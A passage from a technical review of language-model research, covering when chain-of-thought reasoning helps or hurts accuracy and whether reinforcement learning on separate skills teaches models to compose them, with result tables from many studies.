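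The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement from chain-of-thought came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. On MuSiQue, whose questions each join several facts, chain-of-thought made no overall difference.

Sprague and colleagues tested which part of the work the steps help with by having models write a plan first, such as a Python program for a word problem. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it in writing. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the improvement, and the rest came from working through it. Running the program on a computer usually did even better. So written steps mainly help a model execute operations it has already chosen.

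These results are about prompting, but training a model to reason can help on a wider range of tasks. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (*Scale or Reason?*, 2025) had one large model answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They trained one set of smaller models on the long reasoning traces and another on the short answers. The table shows how many points training on the traces added or removed for the smallest and largest of five model sizes.

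| Training data | Test | 0.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, open-ended | +16.4 | +8.1 |
| General | General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | +8.1 |
| General | Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +21.1 |
| General | Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.7 |
| Mathematics only | General, open-ended | −23.6 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | General, multiple-choice | −14.9 | +8.7 |
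| Mathematics only | Mathematics, open-ended | −5.3 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics only | Mathematics, multiple-choice | −8.2 | +7.6 |

The traces helped in 28 of 40 comparisons across all five model sizes. Ten of the 12 losses followed training on mathematics alone, and most were in small models. The short answers may also have contained some working, so this may compare long reasoning with brief reasoning rather than with none. The traces were also 5 to 20 times as long as the short answers. For the same training computation, a larger model trained on short answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on traces.

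*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) covers tasks closer to a chain of known operations. On five tasks that involve recalling items or tracking a changing state, models trained to think beat the ordinary versions consistently, often by a wide margin.

### Guessing the rule from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of cases where chain-of-thought does worse than answering directly. They gave 16 models a few inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, then asked for the output of a new input. The examples contained no written reasoning, and the chain-of-thought prompt only told the model to reason before answering.

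One of the nine datasets, MiniSCAN, is much like opposition and swap. The model translates invented words, some of which stand for operations. In one prompt, "synieusk" becomes "flauw" and "syneaum" becomes "hyaently", but "synieusk thrioks syneaum" becomes "hyaently flauw", because "thrioks" means that the two parts change places. Another invented word means "repeat what comes before this three times".

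Direct answering had the higher average on every dataset.

| Dataset | What the model has to produce | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | A transformed grid of symbols | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | A smaller transformed grid | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | A transformed row of symbols | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | The missing symbol in a pattern | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| List Function | A transformed list of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% |
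| SCAN | Actions for a command | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | A translation of invented words | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| COGS | A sentence in an artificial language | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | A sentence translated by invented rules | 37.7% | 34.2% |

The average loss was 5.1 points. Two more elaborate prompting methods did even worse, including one that asked the model to imagine three experts discussing the problem. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples, the loss grew as they added examples.

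Individual models didn't always lose. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, did slightly better with steps on SCAN, MiniSCAN and SALT.

### Why the reasoning gets in the way

Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons why answering directly can beat chain-of-thought. With chain-of-thought, the model often writes the wrong rule. Its reasoning text also separates the examples from the answer, which makes it harder for the model to match the new case to the examples without writing a rule.

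One experiment tested the effect of separating the answer from the prompt by having six models write irrelevant text before answering. The models either recited up to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. But on MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. So the content of the reasoning must also do some harm.

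In a second test, the researchers removed any final answer from the model's reasoning and moved the reasoning to the top of the prompt, before the examples. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought but lower than with direct answering. This is the expected result if both causes contribute.

The models were also tested separately on finding the rule and on applying it once they had it. On List Function and MiniSCAN, they were better at applying the correct rule than at finding it. On MiniSCAN, they did both for only 5.3% of the questions but got 16.7% right with chain-of-thought, so many of the right answers must have come with a wrong rule.

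In one List Function task, the hidden rule is to keep everything after the first 0, so [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] should become [53, 40, 93]. Llama 3.1 405B wrote a program that picks out numbers smaller than the one before them, with a special case for 0. That program would have produced [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model then gave the correct answer.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that implicit matching often produces the correct answer despite bad reasoning. Among correct chain-of-thought answers on List Function, cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering succeeded were 7.5 times as common as cases where the rule was right but direct answering failed. On MiniSCAN, the ratio was 3.6.

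This is good evidence that the stated rule often didn't produce the answer, but it doesn't show what did. The researchers measured implicit matching by having the model answer the same question directly in a separate run. They also checked each List Function program on other inputs, so a program that worked for the original question could still count as wrong.

### Is it a failure to combine skills?

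SCAN, MiniSCAN, COGS and SALT most clearly require combining skills, but they show some of the smallest losses, averaging 3.7 points compared with 6.4 for the four datasets of grids and symbols. Their losses should be the largest if combining skills were the main problem. The comparison is rough, because the grid puzzles can also require several operations and the datasets differ in difficulty. But together with the models' trouble finding rules, it suggests that guessing the rule is a larger problem than combining skills.

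This account also doesn't explain the error in the running example very well. After "Shrink Disrespect #", the model has written only a few tokens, whereas the irrelevant texts in the separation test were at least about 150 tokens long. The chain also doesn't state a rule that could be wrong. A better explanation is still the one Liu, Xu and colleagues proposed for the word tasks, that the model matches examples to the wrong steps.

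A model that has to infer the meaning of * and # can misunderstand them, or it can understand them and apply one at the wrong step. Showing the middle line in an example helps the model infer what the symbols mean because it gives the output of each operation separately. MiniSCAN's prompts also showed some words separately, but they never included a worked chain.

### Longer reasoning and hidden rules

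Zheng and colleagues also tested three reasoning models on three of the datasets. The table compares the reasoning models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model the same size as DeepSeek-R1, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best average of the four models they used for direct answering.

| Model and method | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
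| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain-of-thought | 15.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| o1-mini | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly, and twice as well as DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary chain-of-thought. A long trace lets a model propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another, which may make up for the harm from chain-of-thought. But the reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the models that answered directly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current reasoning models infer rules.

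*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses with hidden rules in chess, poker, dice and blackjack. Models saw a short record of play and had to state the rules. Most models got over 90% of the normal rules right. Some special rules combined familiar moves, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

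This experiment compares different models instead of one model in two modes. For example, the DeepSeek reasoning model had 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion, so some of the difference in results may come from size.

Jin and colleagues trace the failures to choosing the wrong sub-problem, solving it incorrectly, or stopping at the wrong time. They describe the model's distance from the correct answer after step k as

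e_k = (1 − γα) e_{k−1} − γε_k,

where γ is the weight the model gives to the new step, α is how well the sub-problem suits the task, and ε_k is random error. With γ = 0.5, a perfectly chosen sub-problem (α = 1) halves the previous error. A misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter, even if the model solves it perfectly. A bad choice of sub-problem is similar to selecting the wrong operation, although here the model is still looking for the rule.

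They also claim to prove that the expected error first falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so there is always a best length. This doesn't follow when every step has the same weight and the same average quality, because their equation then makes the expected squared error either fall throughout or rise throughout. A best length somewhere in the middle requires the weight or average quality to vary between steps.

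People can also do worse when they reason aloud about a pattern. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on six kinds of task where deliberation hurts human performance. Chain-of-thought lowered the models' scores on three of them: recognising images, classifying items by a pattern with exceptions, and learning an artificial grammar. In a grammar task, the model sees strings that follow hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow them too. It can succeed by noticing familiar letter combinations, without being able to state the rules.

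### Tasks that are already easy

In other cases, the rule is obvious and the model has little room to improve. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on small text operations such as counting characters and finding the longest string. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes, which read the same in both directions, but only when the prompt contained examples.

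| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the model missed 91 of the 400 true palindromes when thinking and 37 when not thinking. In both modes, it almost never labelled a non-palindrome as a palindrome. The task requires a single judgement about one string, so the extra misses can't be a failure to combine the kinds of skill discussed here.

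The researchers suspect that reasoning disrupts answers the model would get right without it. That doesn't explain why reasoning helped when there were no examples. Perhaps the examples, which showed only short answers, led the model to check the string less carefully, but nobody has tested this.

Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with and without thinking on the four tasks where accuracy was already high. DeepSeek-R1-32B seemed to gain from thinking on several tasks, but its "non-thinking" setting didn't really turn the reasoning off, so the comparison isn't a fair test.

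*Task Complexity Matters* (2026), a study of how well models identify feelings in text, also found that the effect of thinking depended on the task's difficulty. When the models had to choose among many specific emotions, thinking raised the score in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, it lowered the score in 36% to 57% of comparisons.

How much a model reasons may matter, as well as whether it reasons at all. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on questions about what people know and believe. On the difficult questions, thinking and non-thinking modes each did better in some cases. Asking the non-thinking models for an ordinary chain of thought considerably raised their scores on the harder benchmark.

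### Steps in a required format

Even when written steps help, requiring a model to write them in a particular format can make its answers less accurate. He, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this in preliminary tests for *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which mainly studies how training on separate skills affects a model's ability to combine them. Their tasks give the model a data structure, such as a list, and a series of insertions and deletions to carry out. The final answer was consistently less accurate when the model had to report each intermediate state in a form that a program could check. Requiring the output in JSON, a strict format for structured data, also lowered accuracy.

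He et al. give no figures for either effect. Their usual prompt already told the model to work step by step, so they compared free reasoning with prescribed reasoning, not with direct answering. They suggest that a fixed format may stop a model from going back to correct itself.

This result is compatible with the success of numbered steps in the word tasks. Those numbers pointed the model to the right examples, whereas the format in the data-structure tasks existed for the checking program and didn't help the model choose an operation.

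The required output format could also explain part of the loss measured in *The Curse of CoT*. Zheng and colleagues required JSON for both methods, so a chain-of-thought reply had to fit all its reasoning into one field, while a direct reply had to fit only a short answer. Repeating the test with free text would show how much of the loss came from that requirement.

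## Does training on separate skills teach a model to combine them?

Developers would save a lot of work if a model could learn skills separately and then combine them by itself, because single-operation tasks are easier to write and check, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. When Ramesh and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on single functions, the models didn't learn to combine them. Researchers have since reached conflicting conclusions from tests of pretrained models that write out their reasoning. Differences in the combinations each model was trained on before and during reinforcement learning explain most of the conflict.

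### Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, make the strongest case that a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They used 25 functions on strings of characters. The functions have meaningless names, such as func_16 for the one that removes repeated adjacent letters, so a model can use a function only if it has learned what that function does.

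In the first of two training stages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the definition of one function at a time and worked out its result for a given string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the questions, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples so that it learned to recall each function from its name. In the second stage, the definitions stayed hidden and the model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final string. One version was trained on single functions and another on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)).

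A third version learned from the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning, a form of imitation in which a model attempts problems and then trains on its own correct solutions. For the second stage, the researchers also split the functions into two sets, one for practice and one for the test, so the test questions combined functions that the model had learned one at a time but had not used in the second stage.

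| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

The model trained on single functions answered about 90% of single-function questions correctly, so its difficulty was in combining functions. Training on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on questions that combined four, from 1% to about 15%.

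Accuracy still falls quickly as functions are added. If the 64% on pairs came from independent errors, the model would apply each function correctly 80% of the time and get three in a row right 51% of the time, but its actual accuracy on three is 27%. The drop isn't necessarily a failure to combine skills, because some functions, such as one that appends the reversed string to the original, make the string longer and the next step harder.

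Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to questions with three functions. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, most failures came from ignoring part of the question. In a two-function example, a model correctly explained func_7 but never mentioned func_2, which it also had to apply. Most other failures came from misreading how the functions fit together. After the training, the model no longer ignored functions, and it most often failed by carrying out a single function incorrectly. So the training mainly improved how the model selected operations, and errors in executing them remained. The classification may exaggerate this shift, because it counts an execution error only if the model handled the combination correctly, so weaker models could have made many execution errors that were not counted.

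On questions with five functions, a model trained with reinforcement learning on both single functions and pairs led the original model by 4 points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 points with roughly 1,000 attempts. This is evidence against the criticism that reinforcement learning only makes a model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. If that were true, the original model should catch up when it gets many attempts.

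The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, it can answer 95 + 18 − 14. The models in the table below learned the basics of Countdown by imitation, but their reinforcement learning used only strings.

| Reinforcement learning on strings | Countdown with three numbers |
|---|---|
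| None | About 17% |
| Single functions | About 20% |
| Single functions and pairs | 35% |

A model with the same practice on strings but no training on Countdown failed completely, so it needed the basic skills of the new task as well. It is less clear that the ability to combine skills carried over, because practice on pairs also trains a model to write longer solutions, which could help with Countdown. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that people often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems.

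### Separate skills first, combinations later

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar recipe with questions about invented people. The prompt gives some of the facts, and the model has to recall others from training. For example, one question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall who the editor's business partner is.

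The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B either on the two skills separately (recalling facts and reading them from the prompt) or on questions that needed both. They then tested each version on questions that needed both skills.

| Fine-tuning data | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Sequence with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
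| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Training on separate skills alone did badly on all three kinds of question. But it was a much better starting point for reinforcement learning on combined questions, which greatly improved the model trained on separate skills and barely improved the one trained on combined questions. On sequences with a new relation, the model trained on separate skills finished ahead no matter how the researchers split the combined questions between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On familiar sequences, the model trained on combined questions finished slightly ahead when more than 70% of those questions were used for fine-tuning.

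However, the "separate" data already included a kind of composition. Each question joined two to five facts from the same source, and its solution showed the steps. Reinforcement learning therefore had to teach the model to combine facts from the two sources, but not how to link facts in several steps.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining too. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". It was pretrained on random sequences of single replacements, in both directions. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a given symbol, and it got a reward if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended on that symbol. It could write only 256 tokens, so many problems were too long to solve one replacement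 at a time.

The model learned to merge steps. It might turn "bae" straight into "a" instead of first turning it into "bc", although the pretraining data contained no merged steps. Merged steps started to become more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single replacements after about 12,500. They allowed the final model to solve the hardest kind of problem within 16 attempts, whereas the pretrained model had solved none of 32 such problems in 1,024 attempts each.

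This is composition in the opposite direction from chain-of-thought, because the model learns to leave out intermediate results that it could have written. It also shows what a reward for the final answer does to the steps. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more shortcuts that broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how the two methods use failed attempts. Suppose a model makes G attempts at a problem and n of them succeed. If a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, their form of reinforcement learning changes its frequency in proportion to

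k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

For example, if an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, the result is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the shortcut becomes rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates the four successes in full, including the two with the shortcut.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the example, 11 of the 16 attempts contain the shortcut but only half of the successes do, so imitating the successes should also make the shortcut rarer. The failures probably make the correction stronger or less noisy without changing its direction.

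Pretraining determined whether the model learned to merge steps. The researchers compared two sets of pretraining data with about the same share of steps that shorten the string. The model later learned to merge these steps when they more often directly followed each other in the pretraining data, but largely failed to when they were more scattered. So the model needed examples of operations in sequence, not just frequent examples of each operation.

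They found similar results with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model they fine-tuned to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at four difficulty levels where removing one gate at a time would exceed the length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model rarely solved any of them, even in 1,024 attempts.

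### Where separate training falls short

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on problems that needed both. The model improved considerably on the single skills but still failed to combine them in almost all cases.

Their test problems require more than applying one skill after another, however. In one case, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

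x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. A model that looks for real roots, as in training, will find 1 for the first polynomial and 2 and −2 for the second, and may conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. To solve the problem, it has to notice that the shared factor has no real roots. Sun and colleagues chose such problems to test whether a model can integrate skills and not just apply them in sequence. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about tasks of the form f(g(x)).

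Another reason for the poor result, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that nothing in OMEGA's training rewarded the model for combining skills. Their own model, after training on single functions, did just as badly at combining three.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did reward combinations in *Select and Improve* and sometimes saw no benefit, so that answer doesn't cover their results. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. In some problems the model has to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it has to work back from the result to the starting number. A composite problem links several of these, so the answer to one part becomes an input to the next.

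Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one model on data that included two-part composite problems and another on data without them. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on composite problems with three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual parts. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition to longer chains but can't create it from scratch, and they note that this is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result.

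He and colleagues used their data-structure tasks to compare reinforcement learning on single operations with reinforcement learning on sequences. In both cases, the model got a reward only for the correct final state. In a short sequence, the model might start with [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1 (counting from 0). The states are

[1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 4, 3] → [2, 4, 3] → [2, 5, 4, 3].

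The table shows the effect of each kind of training on sequences for the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Kind of sequence | After training on single operations | After training on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | Slight improvement | Clear improvement |
| Insertions and deletions | Little or no improvement | Clear improvement |
| Branches that later merge | Little improvement, soon near zero on longer problems | Much better, but falls sharply with length |

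Models trained on sequences were also generally about as good at single operations as models trained on single operations. Two other models, from the OLMo and Llama families, showed the same pattern on mixed insertions and deletions.

The researchers also counted how often each sequence switched between insertion and deletion. The model trained on single operations did barely better than the original, regardless of the number of switches. This suggests that it had not learned to switch between skills, although accuracy on switches also depends on handling the states the switches produce.

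In a small test on tool use, training on requests that needed one call to a program also carried over poorly to requests that needed several. This test resembles f(g(x)) less closely because it used parallel calls, which don't normally depend on each other's results.

### Why accuracy on single steps guarantees so little

He and colleagues proved a bound that shows how a model can be good at single operations and bad at sequences:

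probability of failure ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, averaged over the training data. C measures how rare the contexts of a composite task are in those data. A context is the next operation and its input, or several operations if more than one could come next. Each context has a ratio: the average number of times it comes up in a composite task with no earlier mistake by the model, divided by its share of the single-skill data. C is the largest of these ratios.

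The bound holds because a composite task can fail only if the model makes a first mistake at some step, and the probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of a first mistake at each step. C is at least the number of steps. A task with 20 steps contains 20 contexts, while the shares in the training data add up to 1, so at least one ratio must be 20 or more.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets 1% of single operations wrong. If the single-skill data contain contexts in the same proportions as the composite task, C is 20, and the model fails at most 20 × 1% = 20% of the time. This is close to the 18% that independent errors would give.

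Now suppose every task includes two deletions from the top of a tree, but such deletions make up only 0.1% of the single-skill data. C is then at least 2 / 0.001 = 2,000, so the bound is at least 2,000%, which guarantees nothing. The model could fail every task and still have a 1% error rate on single operations, because always getting these deletions wrong would add only 0.1 percentage points to that rate.

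Switching between skills can increase C, because a deletion may leave a state in which insertions are rare in the single-skill data. In tasks with branches, several operations can be ready at once, and the model has to choose one. Single-skill data never contain such a choice, so adding more can't remove this difficulty. Even a model that never makes an error on single operations isn't guaranteed to choose correctly.

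The bound also assumes that errors depend only on the operations that are due and their inputs, not on the rest of the model's context. This may be wrong for the running example, where the * left in the question could lead the model to apply opposition again even if the training data covers swaps well.

Success on composite tasks is a stronger guarantee of skill at single operations than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 5% of composite tasks gets at most 5% of first steps wrong. It should therefore do well on single operations that resemble those first steps. The assumption is more realistic for long updates to a data structure than for easy word problems, where models often recover from a wrong step.

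### Choosing what to use next

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the ability to solve composite tasks into skills and routing. A skill transforms its input, and routing determines which earlier results the next skill receives. The paper extends Yuan and colleagues' string task with ten routing patterns. In one, the third function receives only the output of the first, and in another it receives the outputs of the first and second joined.

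Routing overlaps with operation selection but isn't the same. Kong and colleagues' definition of routing includes choosing which part of an expression to work on next. But in their experiments, the question names the functions and the source of the input varies, which is closer to carrying a result forward than to choosing an operation. For example, the wrong answer "Respect Grow" in the word task is a routing error if the model swapped the original words, and a selection error if it applied both operations to its middle line.

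The researchers first fine-tuned a model on written solutions with three functions. They then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or new practice with three, and tested it on unseen combinations of four.

| Training | Accuracy with four functions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on three functions | 42.6% |

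Training on single functions did help here, perhaps because the model had already been shown how to combine them. But training on combinations helped almost four times as much, and it also taught the model the single functions. In a model trained only on sets of three functions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points over fine-tuning alone.

Kong and colleagues removed 8 of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, which lowered accuracy on combinations that used them. Putting the functions back one at a time did little for longer combinations, while putting back combinations that contained them restored much of the loss. The same happened when they removed a routing pattern, or way of passing on results, and then put back shorter combinations that used it. So a model seems to need practice in using each skill and routing pattern as part of a larger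 task.

Models did best on unseen combinations when the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data didn't overlap, and worst when the fine-tuning data already included everything in the reinforcement learning data. This overlap may also be why Cheng and colleagues' model gained so little from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on combined questions.

### What each model had already seen

The next table compares the main experiments by the skill combinations in their training data. It leaves out the original pretraining data of the Llama and Qwen models, which the researchers couldn't control.

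| Study | Combinations before reinforcement learning | Combinations during reinforcement learning | Effect on the combinations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | None | Almost none beyond two functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs | Large, including for three and four functions |
| Sun and colleagues | None | None | Rarely any |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None with linked parts | Three to five parts | None |
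| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large |
| He and colleagues | None | None | Little or none |
| He and colleagues | None | Sequences | Large |
| Kong and colleagues | Three functions | None | 10 points |
| Kong and colleagues | Three functions | Three functions | 38 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains within one source | Chains across both sources | Large |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Sequences of single steps | Problems too long for single steps | Large |

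No study found that training on separate skills alone reliably teaches a model to combine them. Even Yuan and colleagues, who are the most optimistic, found that the model needed a reward for solving combinations, so their result is compatible with OMEGA's.

The studies disagree about whether a model must see some combinations before reinforcement learning begins. Yuan and colleagues' model didn't need any in its fine-tuning data, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model did. Kong and colleagues' theory could explain the difference. In their theory, reinforcement learning can strengthen a way of solving problems only if the model already uses it sometimes and succeeds more often when it does.

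For example, suppose a model applies both required functions in 10% of its attempts, and gets 60% of those attempts right but only 2% of the others. Both functions then appear in 77% of the rewarded attempts, so training pushes the model strongly towards using both. If the model never applies both functions, no rewarded attempt contains the combination, so training has no examples of it to reinforce.

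The difficulty of the first combinations therefore matters a lot. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more linked parts and gave their model eight attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight. If it succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, that chance falls to 0.8%, so the model almost never has a successful attempt to learn from.

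Other differences could have contributed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used about 1,000 problems for reinforcement learning and penalised their model for moving far from its starting behaviour. Yuan and colleagues used 50,000 problems and no such penalty. To test whether a lack of early successes explains the failure, researchers could give the unsuccessful model two-part problems before any longer ones during reinforcement learning. If it still didn't improve, that explanation would be less convincing.

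Developers can build suitable combinations from problems they already have. *Composition-RL* (2026) automatically joins several problems into a new one whose answer a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model often reaches the point where it solves many of its training problems on every attempt. It then learns nothing more from them, because there are no failures to compare with the successes. Joining these problems makes them hard enough to be useful again, and a model that can solve each part has a reasonable chance of sometimes solving the whole.

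Another option is to change how the model writes its steps. Yin, Liu and colleagues do this in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), which He and colleagues describe as an attempt to transfer training on single skills to composite tasks. This approach resembles the labelled examples that helped in the word task. But the model doesn't practise choosing between operations just by using a uniform layout, so the approach would probably work best if training also included some composite tasks.
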